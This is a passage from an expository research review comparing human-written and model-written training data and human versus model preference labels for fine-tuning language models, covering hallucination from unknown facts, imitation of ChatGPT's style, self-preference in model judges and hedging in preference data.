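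A more recent experiment, *TraceForge* (Wang, 2026), kept the answers fixed and changed which model wrote the reasoning. It did not test human-written reasoning. Wang trained one copy of Qwen3.5 9B on 5,000 examples from coding sessions in which Anthropic's Fable 5 had written both the reasoning and the answers. A second copy was trained on the same answers with new reasoning from a generator that imitated the Qwen family's style. The second copy scored 59.5% on an extended version of MBPP, against 52.4% for the first, and led at all five checkpoints. On an extended version of HumanEval, it led by only six problems out of 164. That lead is weak evidence of a real difference, because each condition had only one training run and the first copy's HumanEval score fell from 61.6% to 33.5% between two checkpoints before recovering to 64.6%. The paper also promotes a service that supplies such reasoning.

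Another of Wang's results is evidence against familiarity as a complete explanation. When Qwen3.8-Max, a much larger model from the student's own family, wrote both the reasoning and the answers, the student scored only 47.0% on HumanEval and 24.6% on MBPP, although the prompts were the same and the style should have been familiar. Wang suggests that the teacher's ability limits what the student can learn.

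The 2024 finding still holds for several newer models, but only where the model can learn something from the questions. The finding concerns reasoning and code, and a well-reasoned answer can still contain a false claim about history or medicine.

### Facts the model does not know

Demonstrations can cause factual errors even when every answer is true. Training a model on answers it has no basis for may reward it for stating things it cannot recall. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* with short factual questions, such as where a place is or who founded an organization.

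They first asked Google's PaLM 2-S model each question many times, using ten different sets of example questions and collecting both its most probable answer and random samples. If it never gave the correct answer, they classed the fact as unknown. They then built training sets of equal size in which the share of unknown facts ranged from 0% to 100%, and measured accuracy on separate questions. Since the model had to answer those from facts it had learned before this training, they used a fall in accuracy as their measure of hallucination (confidently stating something false).

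The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. When the researchers stopped training at the point of highest accuracy on held-out questions, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the unknown facts had barely reduced accuracy because the model had not yet learned most of them. At this early stopping point, a model trained only on unknown facts correctly answered 95.6% of the questions it had originally known best, but after 50 passes it answered only 55.8%.

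A linear formula fitted the results closely:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 · k − 8.3 · u

Here k is the share of all training examples that were known facts the model had learned to answer correctly, and u is the same share for unknown facts. If half the training examples are known facts and half are unknown, predicted accuracy is 40.6% when the model has learned all the known facts and none of the unknown ones, and falls to 36.4% once it has learned the unknown ones too. Removing unknown facts from the training set prevented most of this decline.

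The choice of questions caused the damage here, since the researchers never changed who wrote the answers. Any accurate person or model would have given the same one- or two-word answers. Later work, described in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), suggests that the damage may spread because newly learned answers become more probable even in unrelated contexts.

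The writer of a longer answer has more choice about which facts to include. A person asked for a brief history of coffee can include a dozen facts that the model in training has never learned, or stick to well-known ones. In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) compared human-written and model-written answers to 3,200 prompts of this kind from OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations with human-written answers. They had the pretrained Llama 2 70B answer each prompt after seeing five human answers to similar ones. They then fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on each set of answers and asked the resulting models for biographies of 183 people. An automatic method called FActScore split each biography into short claims and checked them against Wikipedia.

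| Version of Llama 2 70B | Correct claims per biography | False claims per biography | FActScore (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, shown five example biographies | 15.3 | 13.5 | 53.1 |
| Trained on its own answers | 19.6 | 20.6 | 48.5 |
| Trained on human answers | 21.1 | 26.8 | 44.7 |

The model trained on human answers made the most correct claims, but also twice as many false ones as the pretrained model. Some of the fall in FActScore may come from its longer biographies, which have to include more obscure facts. Training on human answers also made the model slightly better at following instructions. On 141 other factual prompts, however, the percentage of correct claims was slightly higher with human answers (54.4) than with the model's own (53.3).

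The prompts were identical, so the difference between the two fine-tuned models came from who wrote the answers. But the number of answers per prompt also differed, with one written by a human and ten sampled from the model. The researchers also did not directly check which facts in the human answers Llama 2 had not already learned. When they used human answers for creative and conversational prompts and the model's own answers for factual ones, FActScore rose to 49.5% and the model followed instructions about as well as before.

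A smaller experiment by Lin and colleagues shows that model-written answers can cause the same problem. Llama 2 7B wrote 500 biographies from memory and another 500 of the same people using retrieved documents. Retrieval made the second set more accurate, but training on it gave a slightly lower FActScore than training on the first, 35.7% against 37.9%. DPO had a much larger effect. FActScore fell to 23.5% when the biographies written with documents were preferred and those from memory were rejected. It was 41.6% when all the answers came from memory and were ranked by FActScore. The first set of pairs had the same weakness as some of the data described earlier, because the label always matched the way the answer had been written.

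These results suggest that replacing contractors with a model will reduce factual errors if the replacement has the same knowledge as the model being trained. A much stronger model could introduce as many unfamiliar facts as a person, or more. It might also write longer answers. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) reports that human answers averaged 104 words on Reddit questions and 126 on StackExchange questions, while chat models' answers to the same questions averaged 202 and 287. A model that learns to write twice as much has more opportunities to make false claims.

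The newer comparisons of human and model writers measured reasoning, math and code, so they do not show whether FLAME's result holds for current models. If a model learned more facts in pretraining, fewer of the facts in a contractor's answers should be new to it, so the effect might be smaller.

### Copying a stronger model's manner

In 2023, many developers were training open models on ChatGPT's answers, hoping to match it cheaply. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested this approach by training Meta's LLaMA models on a broad collection of conversations with ChatGPT, mostly ones that users had shared online. Crowdworkers rated about 70% of the best imitation model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's, even though many contained errors that a judge without expert knowledge could easily miss.

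The copies did learn ChatGPT's style. GPT-4 classified the tone as authoritative in 57% of the original LLaMA model's answers and in 98% or 99% of the copies' answers. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original model also used a list 13% of the time, and the copy with the most training data did so 81% of the time. When asked how one reinforcement learning algorithm improves on another, a copy produced an introduction, a list of differences and a summary, much as ChatGPT had, but its description of the algorithms was wrong.

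On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions that people had typed into a search engine, the broad conversations made the models worse. Gudibande and colleagues then had ChatGPT write 6,000 short questions and answers in the style of that test and trained new copies on those:

| Training data, all answered by ChatGPT | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad conversations | 10 | 15 |
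| Short factual questions | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31. Both training sets had the same writer, so a change of writer cannot explain the 12-point gap between their results. The choice of questions is a more likely cause, but the two sets also differed in size and in the form of their answers. Natural Questions gives credit only for an exact match to a short answer. A model could therefore lose points by learning to reply in paragraphs, or gain them by learning to reply in a few words, without any change in what it knows. Gudibande and colleagues acknowledge that conversational training may conflict with benchmarks of this kind.

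The experiment also does not show that ChatGPT's answers cause more factual errors than human answers, because no model was trained on human answers to the same prompts. Some of the data for that comparison was available, since one source of the broad conversations was a corpus built to compare human and ChatGPT answers. The researchers used only the ChatGPT answers from it.

Its results do support the narrower conclusion that a few tens of thousands of model-written answers are enough to pass on a confident tone and frequent use of lists, but add little general knowledge. More imitation data did not improve results on the paper's benchmarks, while a larger base model did. The knowledge gap may have narrowed since then, because current open models are far more capable than LLaMA was, but a model can still copy the tone of an expert answer on a subject where its knowledge is poor.

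### The writer's own mistakes

Writers can also pass on their own mistakes, as with the contractor who believes antibiotics work for colds. The best evidence on how far models copy such mistakes comes from math, where researchers can check answers automatically.

A moderate number of wrong answers may do little harm. In the test mentioned earlier, GPT-4 got 175 of 1,000 algebra problems wrong. Ren, Chen and Liu trained models on all 1,000 answers, on only the 825 correct ones, and on a set that replaced the 175 wrong answers with rewritten human solutions. Llama 3 scored 50.4%, 50.1% and 50.0% respectively, and Mistral scored 30.1%, 29.3% and 29.3%. The last set kept every prompt, so losing the harder questions can't explain why its scores were no higher.

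Chandra and colleagues also trained models only on solutions with wrong final answers. On MBPP, they used the same 354 problems for the human solutions and for Gemma's incorrect programs, which ran but failed at least one test. Training on the incorrect programs still gave better results, by 3 to 17 points depending on the model. On GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B reached 59% accuracy after training on Gemma's wrong solutions, compared with 39% after training on human solutions. Gemma made few mistakes on GSM8K, so only 594 problems had a wrong solution to use. These problems were probably harder than average, so the GSM8K difference may reflect the choice of problems as well as who wrote the solutions.

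Solutions with wrong final answers can be useful because much of their reasoning is sound. The researchers read ten such solutions from Gemma and found that six had only minor problems. Of ten with correct final answers, four were fundamentally flawed. In one, Gemma counted some combinations of school courses twice but still reached the right total. Filtering demonstrations by their final answers, as many developers do, would keep this solution and discard some better ones.

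Training on thoroughly bad reasoning does lower accuracy. Chandra and colleagues had Gemma write solutions full of invented formulas and false lemmas, mixed them with its correct solutions, and trained Gemma 2 2B on the result. Its accuracy on MATH was 23% with no flawed solutions, 18% when a quarter were flawed, 14% at half, 12% at three quarters and 8% when all were flawed. Training on the human solutions gave 17%. Correctness also mattered in Countdown, a game where the player combines a few given numbers to reach a target. Gemma 2 2B reached 36% after training on correct solutions and 16% after training on wrong ones. The same model wrote both sets, so a difference between human and model style could not have caused the gap.

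Correct final answers can also hide mistakes that a model has copied. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) trained models on artificial grade-school math problems and used a program to check every step of their reasoning. Models trained on reasoning from unrelated problems still answered 82% of problems correctly when the test resembled the training data, but they never wrote a valid chain of reasoning. Users who read the explanations would encounter these errors, which a benchmark that scores only the answers would not detect.

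The mistakes that a model copies come directly from the writer, but the questions determine how often they appear. The math results are a poor guide to false beliefs because a wrong calculation usually sits among correct steps and one slip seldom resembles the next, whereas a writer with a misconception will state it the same way each time. If one model writes the whole dataset, its misconceptions will appear wherever they are relevant. Contractors may disagree with one another, which could weaken the effect on the model, unless they share a misconception or look up the answers in the same unreliable source.

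An experiment could test this by having people and a model answer the same factual questions, then having experts mark every false statement in both sets of answers. The researchers could train one model on each set, ask both models about the same subjects in new words, and count how often each repeated the errors in its own training answers. Errors that both models made equally often would have to come from somewhere else, such as pretraining or a tendency to answer even when the model lacks the information.

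## Replacing human preference labels with model labels

A model in training learns from a judge's choice of answer, not from anything the judge writes, so replacing human judges could matter less than replacing human writers. Lee and colleagues tested replacing human judges in 2023 by having a model relabel three datasets that people had already judged.

One dataset contained 92,000 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. The other two came from HH-RLHF and covered helpful and harmless conversation, with more than 40,000 training pairs each. The model judge was PaLM 2 L, a large version of a Google model. For each dataset, the researchers trained one reward model on the human labels and another on PaLM's. They then used each reward model to train PaLM 2 XS, a much smaller version, by reinforcement learning. Human evaluators assessed the results:

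| Measure | SFT model | Trained on human labels | Trained on model labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary preferred to the SFT model's | | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful answer preferred to the SFT model's | | 64% | 63% |
| Answer rated harmless | 64% | 76% | 88% |

When evaluators compared the two trained versions, they preferred the model-labeled one 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for helpful answers. Neither figure differs significantly from half. But the evaluators rated only about 2,000 sets of answers across all the paper's experiments, so the comparisons could have missed a difference of a few points.

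Both trained versions wrote longer summaries than the SFT model, and people tend to prefer longer summaries. Adjusting for length lowered the win rates against the SFT model to 61% for human labels and 59% for model labels. Length therefore explains much of the improvement over SFT, but not why the two kinds of labels did about equally well.

People and PaLM labeled the same prompts and candidate answers to train the reward models, but the two setups differed in more than the judge. PaLM judged each pair in both orders, gave graded labels and followed different instructions, while each person gave a single choice. For summaries, the two reward models also started from different checkpoints. In HH-RLHF, the crowdworkers had judged answers to their own prompts, whereas PaLM judged answers to other people's. The final evaluators also read other people's conversations, which may have brought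 their verdicts closer to PaLM's than to the crowdworkers'. This could account for part of the 12-point gap in harmlessness. The gap is also weak evidence about usefulness, because a refusal can count as harmless.

A small model could also serve as the judge. When PaLM 2 XS labeled the summaries, evaluators preferred the model trained on its labels to the SFT model 68% of the time, which was not significantly different from the 71% with the large judge. Yet the small judge agreed with people on only 62.7% of pairs, versus 78.0% for the large one, and in 56% of pairs it chose the same position after the researchers swapped the order of the two summaries.

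### How many labels change, and in which direction

If two judges agree on three quarters of the pairs, the effect of relabeling depends entirely on the remaining quarter. Let a be the share of pairs on which the judges agree. Among the pairs on which they disagree, let w be the share where the new judge moves the label toward the answer with more of some trait, and v the share where it moves the label the other way. Then

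change in the share of labels favoring the trait = (1 − a) × (w − v)

When agreement (a) is 75%, the change is zero if the disagreements split evenly, 5 percentage points if they split 60 to 40, and 25 points if they all go the same way.

In Lee and colleagues' experiment, PaLM's labels matched the human judges' on 78% of summary pairs, 69% of helpfulness pairs and 72% of harmlessness pairs. The summary figure is probably too high for the whole dataset, because it covers only pairs on which the human judge was confident. Replacing the human labels with PaLM's therefore changed nearly a third of the helpfulness labels, but it made no detectable difference to how often people preferred the trained model. Slightly fewer of the harmlessness labels changed, and the rate of harmless answers rose by 12 points.

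A simple model of judging shows how so many labels can change with so little effect. Suppose two judges have exactly the same preferences, but each makes random slips, at rates e₁ and e₂. They agree when both are right or both slip:

a = (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂) + e₁e₂

If both slip 15% of the time, they agree on about 75% of pairs. Replacing one with the other changes a quarter of the labels, but the new labels teach the same preferences. Random slips also weaken a preference in the data without reversing it. If judges choose the more detailed answer 20 points more often than the less detailed one, slips at a rate e reduce that gap to

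measured gap = (1 − 2e) × true gap

which is 14 points when e is 15%. Now suppose that neither judge ever slips, but they disagree whenever the user is mistaken, and mistaken users account for a quarter of the prompts. They also agree 75% of the time, yet relabeling would reverse what the trained model learns about mistaken users.

A reward model's accuracy is also an unreliable guide to the quality of the chat model trained with it. Lee and colleagues measured how often each reward model agreed with the human judge on held-out pairs of answers. The reward models trained on human labels scored 79.3% for summaries, 76.0% for helpfulness and 72.1% for harmlessness, while those trained on PaLM's labels scored 74.2%, 67.8% and 69.7%. This test favors human labels because the correct answers come from the same pool of judges as the human training labels. Despite their higher accuracy, the reward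 models trained on human labels did not produce a better chat model on any of the three tasks.

One set of model labels can produce a less accurate reward model than another and still lead to summaries that people prefer. Giving PaLM more detailed instructions and having it reason before choosing raised its agreement with people on summaries from 76.1% to 78.0%. Evaluators preferred summaries from the model trained with these labels 59% of the time over summaries from the model trained with the earlier labels, although its reward model was less accurate on held-out human labels (74.2% against 77.9%). This experiment compared only two trained models.

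Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, also concluded that judges can produce similar results without agreeing closely. They studied a simulated robot learning to stand, walk or run. One judge was the majority vote of 50 people who compared two clips of the robot's behavior. The other was a hand-written formula for scoring movement, so the experiment did not directly test language models as judges.

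Robots trained on the two kinds of labels performed almost equally well until the last of ten rounds of feedback, even on standing, where the labels matched least. After that, the robots trained on human labels fell behind. On a scale where 1 is the performance of a robot trained directly on the formula, they averaged 0.61 for standing and 0.80 for walking, while those trained on synthetic labels averaged 0.96 and 0.91. The scale favors the synthetic labels because it comes from the same formula that produced them.

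Both judges saw the same clips only in the first round, because later clips came from robots that had already learned different things. Human labels worked better in that round, with scores of 0.87 against 0.69 for walking. Metcalf and colleagues suggest that people guide a robot well while its behavior is poor but struggle to tell good attempts apart. If the same is true of chat answers, replacing human judges would matter more late in training, when the candidates are similar in quality.

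### What human and model judges disagree about

*Uncovering Factor Level Preferences to Improve Human-Model Alignment* (2024) compared how people and models weigh factors chosen in advance, such as fluency and length. Models weighed some factors differently from people, but they came closer to human preferences when judging text than when writing it. This supports the idea that replacing human judges with models is a smaller change than replacing human writers with models.

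A list drawn up in advance can miss differences nobody suspected. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* looked for such differences in 27,734 pairs of answers that people had already judged, taken from Chatbot Arena, Community Alignment and PRISM. GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash judged the same pairs. As Movva and colleagues had done for human preferences, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the differences between the vectors representing the two answers, this time with 32 features. GPT-5.1 described each feature from five strong examples. A smaller model then tested each description on 100 further pairs, and 18 of the 32 descriptions passed.

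For each feature, the researchers took the pairs in which it was active and fitted the formula

P(A chosen) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(α + β·D + γ·x)))

Here D is 1 if answer A has more of the feature and 0 if answer B does, x is the difference in their lengths, and α, β and γ are fitted constants. The feature's effect is the average change in this probability when D goes from 0 to 1 with the lengths held fixed. Because people and models judged the same pairs, the prompts and candidate answers cannot explain a difference between the effect measured for people and the effect measured for models.

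All three models favored answers about concrete structures, traditions and measurable processes, while people favored answers that allowed for flexibility and uncertainty. People and models both tended to choose answers about emotions, empathy and spirituality over answers about personal growth, challenge and resilience, but the effect was at least seven points weaker among people. The judges also differed in how they treated refusals.

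The difference over concreteness is better evidence of a real difference in taste than the one over personal growth. Random errors shrink an effect toward zero but cannot change its sign, so noisier human judgments could explain the difference over personal growth but not the one over concreteness.

The agreement rates do not show how much the judges' preferences differ. Each model agreed with people on 68% to 70.5% of pairs and with the other models on about 82%. Everyone could have the same preferences and still produce those figures if models made mistakes on 10% of pairs and people on 25%. Some of the models' mistakes came from the order of the answers. Claude chose the second answer 61.2% of the time, although the order was random. If Claude always gives the same verdict when it sees the same pair in the same order, it must choose whichever answer comes second on at least 22% of pairs.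 About half of those choices would contradict the human label by chance, which would account for roughly a third of Claude's disagreements with people. Showing each pair in both orders, as Lee and colleagues did, removes most of this problem.

The named features also leave most of the model judges' choices unexplained. All 32 features together predicted those choices with an AUC of 0.61 to 0.66, where guessing scores 0.5. A network trained to predict the choices from the same vectors reached 0.81 to 0.84, but few of its internal features had a clear meaning. *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (2026) compared ratings for pairs of programs and found that a model can reproduce the overall distribution of human opinions without learning what drives people's decisions in particular cases.

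### Judges that prefer their own family's answers

In the same set of 27,734 pairs, GPT-5.1 chose answers from OpenAI's models 12 percentage points more often than people did. Using the same answers for both judges removes one problem that Awuni and colleagues identified, because the quality of each family's answers is the same for both. The gap does not show that GPT-5.1 recognizes answers from its own family or favors them for that reason. Claude and Gemini might also choose OpenAI's answers more often than people do, for instance because all three models favor concrete advice. Comparing how often each model chooses OpenAI's answers would separate GPT-5.1's preference for its own family from a preference that the models share.

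Refusals explain part of the 12 points, because a judge that favors them will seem to favor the company whose models refuse most. In about a quarter of the cases where GPT-5.1 preferred the OpenAI answer and people did not, one answer fulfilled an inappropriate or harmful request and the other did not.

Self-preference can affect training only if the candidate answers come from different writers. If the model in training wrote both answers in every pair, the judge can't favor one for coming from its own family, although it may still prefer the one closer to its own style. The risk is greater in datasets that draw answers from many models or pair human-written text with model-written text.

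People's preference between human and model writing depends on what they are reading. In *AI-AI Bias* (2024), research assistants compared texts without knowing who had written them. They preferred human-written product descriptions to GPT-4's by 138 to 59, but preferred GPT-4's abstracts for scientific papers to human-written ones by 167 to 88. The paper's main finding is that language models favor text written by language models. Replacing the assistants with a model would therefore work against their preference for human-written product descriptions and largely reinforce their preference for GPT-4's abstracts. The assistants were a small group and not real customers, so their exact preferences may not generalize.

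### Advice on Reddit

The concept-discovery researchers also had GPT-5.1 judge 10,418 pairs of comments from Reddit forums on legal and academic advice, using Reddit users' preferences as the human labels. On academic questions, people tended to favor concise, informal comments, while GPT-5.1 favored long, formal ones. On legal questions, people highly rated automated replies that pointed to outside resources, but GPT-5.1 strongly disfavored them. GPT-5.1 also favored advice to take action oneself, such as filing a lawsuit or installing surveillance cameras, less than people did.

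These contrasts need confirmation. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* reports about 30% agreement between GPT-5.1 and Reddit users, although two judges choosing at random would agree on half the pairs. Reversing all of GPT-5.1's choices would raise agreement to about 70%, the same as in the main dataset. Someone may have swapped one set of labels by mistake, which would make the reported contrasts wrong, or Reddit users may really reward what GPT-5.1 dislikes.

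Reddit preferences may be poor training data. When Lee and colleagues tried an earlier version of the collection, neither human nor model labels produced a meaningful improvement over the SFT model after they corrected for length.

### Noticing factual errors

The 27,734-pair comparison does not measure which judges spot errors better, because the researchers removed prompts with an objectively correct answer. Other evidence suggests that people often miss errors when they judge without help. Gudibande and colleagues tested imitation models that made many mistakes, yet crowdworkers rated them highly, and HH-RLHF's crowdworkers preferred answers with broken links.

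*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* asked people to mark errors in model-written answers that varied in assertiveness and complexity. An answer's assertiveness skewed the rate of factual errors they perceived. A label that one answer is more accurate may therefore partly reflect how confident it sounded.

It is less clear that model judges lead to fewer errors. Lee and colleagues noticed that their model trained on human labels sometimes invented details that the one trained on model labels did not. One of its summaries gave a poster's age as 20, though the post never mentioned an age. But a blind comparison of 70 examples found no significant difference in accuracy, coverage or coherence. In one of the paper's own examples, the model trained on model labels made an error. A Reddit user had paid 5,000 kr for a computer and about 2,000 kr for a monitor, but the summary gave the computer's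 price as 7,000 kr. PaLM also misread some of the summaries it judged. One of its explanations criticized a summary for saying that the poster's girlfriend had graduated from college, which the summary did not say.

Newer judges catch more errors. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compares judges on JudgeBench, a set of answer pairs taken from difficult tests of knowledge, reasoning, math and coding. GPT-4o scored 59.8 on average, while o3-mini, a model that reasons at length before answering, scored 86.2 at its highest setting. The gap was smaller on knowledge questions, where GPT-4o scored 50.6 and o3-mini scored 67.5. Reasoning may help a judge more with finding a faulty step in a proof than with checking a fact it doesn't know.

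The same paper tested how much human judges gain from extra help. Starting from a reward model with an average benchmark score of 71.0, the researchers added data that people had checked in three ways:

| What the human judges had | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and the two answers | 71.4 | +0.4 |
| Also a model-written description of the task and guidelines for judging it | 72.1 | +1.1 |
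| Also search engines, chat models and a full set of checking procedures | 74.2 | +3.2 |

The same people judged all three sets, but each set contained different prompts. The researchers chose sets with a similar mix of tasks and found that reward models trained on them beforehand differed by up to 0.6 points. The gain from unaided human judgment is smaller than that difference, but the gain from human judgment with tools is much larger. Contractors with and without a search engine are both "human judges", yet they could differ more from each other than an unaided person differs from a model. A fair comparison of human and model judges would give both the same tools.

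### Combining human and model labels

Developers can combine human and model labels in one dataset. Lee and colleagues trained a reward model on human and PaLM labels together and found no improvement over human labels alone. The resulting summaries beat the SFT model's 71% of the time, compared with 74% for human labels alone in the same test. Driss and colleagues later did better with a mixture, but only after learning how much weight to give each example.

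Another approach is to send people only the pairs that a model is likely to get wrong. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, did this in four steps:

1. GPT-4o labels the pairs, and the researchers train a reward model on its labels.
2. They rank the pairs by how strongly the reward model agrees with GPT-4o's label. The labels at the bottom are the most likely to be wrong.
3. They reverse the labels at the very bottom and send the pairs just above them to people.
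4. They train a new reward model on the human labels, which they repeat four times in the data, and on the model labels most likely to be right. They then return to the second step.

On HH-RLHF, this procedure raised accuracy from 74.7% with GPT-4o's labels to 89.6%, using human labels for 6% of the dataset. On the Reddit summaries, accuracy rose from 78.8% to 88.0% with human labels for 7%. The researchers ran the procedure on a random quarter of each dataset and had the final reward model label the rest. People supplied about 24% of the labels in the HH-RLHF quarter, so the reward model learned from a much higher share of human labels than 6%. When the researchers started from the smaller GPT-4o mini's labels and used no human labels, five rounds raised accuracy only from 75.0% to 75.7% on HH-RLHF and from 74.7% to 75.2% on summaries.

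Accuracy here means agreement with human labels, so it favors them by construction. Xu and colleagues also altered those labels. They trained a reward model on the original labels, then reversed the 25% of HH-RLHF labels and 20% of summary labels with which it disagreed. They used the altered labels both as the correct answers and as the "human" labels that the procedure requested. These labels are easier to predict than real human choices because they follow patterns that a reward model had already learned. If people make mistakes 15% of the time, even a model that perfectly captured their shared preferences would match only 85% of their labels. Lee and colleagues' reward models, trained entirely on human labels, matched 76% and 72% of the original labels in the two parts of HH-RLHF.

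The trained chat models provide more useful evidence. Xu and colleagues ran DPO on a small model, Qwen2.5 3B, with several sets of labels for the same prompts and answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then compared each result with the SFT model on about 4,000 test prompts:

| Labels used for DPO | Win rate, HH-RLHF | Win rate, summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with 6–7% replaced by altered human labels at random | 52.5% | 59.8% |
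| Original human labels | 51.0% | 59.4% |
| Altered human labels | 55.7% | 60.2% |
| Targeted procedure | 58.1% | 62.3% |

The first and third rows amount to another relabeling experiment, which supports Lee and colleagues' result. The original human labels did 1.8 points better than GPT-4o's on HH-RLHF and 0.2 points better on summaries. With 4,000 test prompts, the standard error of such a difference is about 1.1 points, so either gap could be due to chance. As in the earlier experiment, the instructions changed along with the judge. GPT-4o had to weigh helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness together, whereas Anthropic's crowdworkers had judged helpfulness and harm in separate tasks.

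Cleaning the human labels had a larger effect than replacing them. The altered labels raised the win rate on HH-RLHF by 4.7 points over the originals, and the targeted procedure added another 2.4. These win rates measure Claude's preferences rather than agreement with human labels. Each condition also has only one reported figure, with no indication of how much results vary between training runs.

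Liu, Zeng and colleagues found a much larger advantage for human judgment when they filtered public preference data. Adding pairs checked by a group of models raised a reward model's average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while adding pairs checked by people raised it by 2.3. Model checking raised the score by 0.9 points more when the models saw similar examples with human labels than when they worked unaided. But each filter kept different pairs, so the prompts and candidate answers changed as well as the judge. The human judges could also use search engines and chat models. Some of the benchmarks favor human labels by construction because they test agreement with people's preferences, while others test whether the model prefers an objectively correct answer.

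### Dropping pairs on which people disagree

Developers who keep human judges often discard the pairs of responses on which the judges disagree. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), three to five contractors usually compared each pair on a scale from "much better" to "slightly better" in either direction, with no option for a tie. The researchers kept the three most similar judgments of each pair. They dropped 10% of the pairs because even those three were too far apart, and another 22% because the average showed no clear preference, which left 7,118 pairs.

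Agreement among the human annotators rose from 0.489 to 0.878, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some of that rise was inevitable because the researchers had removed the judgments that disagreed most. The measure compares people only with one another, so it provides no evidence about model judges. Higher agreement also does not guarantee better training data. Metcalf and colleagues found that using only the clips on which people agreed strongly did not meaningfully improve their robots.

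The contractors had also rated each answer separately for helpfulness. When two answers received the same rating, the contractors still showed a consistent preference for one of them in 45.5% of cases. Differences between a dataset of human choices and one built from model ratings, such as UltraFeedback, could therefore come from asking for a choice instead of a rating, as well as from the change of judge.

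Filtering out the pairs on which people disagree can hide the effect of replacing human labels with model labels. A model probably differs from the majority most often on those pairs, so a developer who relabels only the remaining ones may find high agreement and conclude that the choice of judge hardly matters. Filtering also changes the prompt distribution if people disagree more about some kinds of requests, such as personal advice, than about others. To avoid both problems, the developer can have the model label every pair before filtering, measure the disagreements on the full set, and then drop the same pairs from the human-labeled and model-labeled versions.

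## Hedging and expressed confidence

Chat models often state wrong answers without any sign of doubt. *The Polite Liar* (2025) gives the common explanation that human judges mark down answers that express uncertainty, and preference training then teaches the model to avoid such answers. If so, a model judge might help only if it penalizes hedging less than people do.

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) put 284 multiple-choice questions to nine models, mostly with prompts that asked for expressions of certainty, and 47% of the confidently worded answers were wrong. Readers evidently treat a plain statement as a confident one. When the researchers showed 25 people the opening words of answers to hard trivia questions, the participants relied on the answer about 90% of the time if it began plainly ("The answer is") and looked it up about 90% of the time if it began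 with a hedge.

More hedging is not necessarily better, though. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) reports that "performed" hesitancy, meaning hesitant wording with little real doubt behind it, is about twice as dense in model-written texts as in texts by human experts or non-experts. A model can hedge too often on questions it can answer and still hedge too rarely on those it can't.

### Hedges in human preference data

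Zhou and colleagues searched preference data and a reward model trained on it for the origin of the overconfidence. They counted hedged phrases and emphatic ones, such as "I'm certain", in four datasets, then gave the reward model questions of the form "What is the capital of X?" with differently worded replies.

| Wording | Share of chosen answers | Share of rejected answers | Average reward score |
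|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | | | 4.03 |
| Emphatic | 2.72% | 2.95% | 0.82 |
| Hedged | 4.47% | 5.02% | −1.86 |

Rejected answers contained hedges slightly more often than chosen ones, at about 502 versus 447 answers per 10,000 pairs. Emphatic phrases were also slightly more common in rejected answers. When a plain answer competed with a hedged one, judges chose the plain one 9% more often. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that preference corresponds to a lead of less than 0.2 points, but the reward model gave plain answers a lead of 5.89 points, which would mean choosing them 99.7% of the time.

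The form of the test may explain much of this discrepancy. The replies were only opening words such as "I think it's" and did not name a capital city, so the reward model was scoring fragments unlike its training data. Later researchers tested the same reward model on complete answers to multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. It scored the plain version of a correct answer higher than the hedged version 64% of the time on questions it could answer, and 49% of the time on the others.

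The audit is also weak evidence about human taste. One of the four datasets is synthetic, so its labels may not reflect human choices. The audit also did not control for correctness. *BiasReducer* (2026) defines hedging bias as a preference about cautious wording that is independent of the answer's quality, but hedged answers are often worse. In Zhou and colleagues' multiple-choice test, 32% of hedged answers were correct, compared with 53% of emphatic ones, so judges who cared only about accuracy would have rejected hedged answers more often.

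Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, compared answers to the same prompts and found almost no penalty for caution. They analyzed 29,347 ratings from PRISM, on a scale from 1 to 100, and controlled for length, formatting and which model wrote the answer. An increase of one standard deviation in caution and caveat phrases changed the rating by 0.05 points (standard error 0.16), while the same increase in refusals and disclaimers about being an AI lowered it by 2.14 points. If an audit counts disclaimers as hedges, raters' dislike of unhelpful answers could look like a dislike of uncertainty. But the analysis didn't control for correctness, and a caution phrase may warn of a danger instead of expressing doubt.

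Human judges can also encourage hedging, as InstructGPT's contractors may have done by following the instruction to reward epistemic humility.

### Judges who miss errors

Judges can discourage hedging without disliking it. Consider a judge who prefers a plain answer by one point when it seems right, and a hedged answer by one point when it seems wrong. The judge recognizes every right answer but notices only a share s of the wrong ones. If the model in training has a probability p of being right, its expected gain from answering plainly is

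p + (1 − p)(1 − 2s)

If the judge notices every error, the model gains by answering plainly only when its probability of being right, p, is above one half, so it should hedge when p is lower. The threshold falls to one third if the judge notices three quarters of the errors, and if it notices only half, the model always gains by answering plainly. Because people often miss errors, under-hedging could come from their limited knowledge rather than their taste. A model judge that caught more errors could then produce better-placed hedges, provided it didn't penalize hedging for its own sake.

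### How model judges treat hedges

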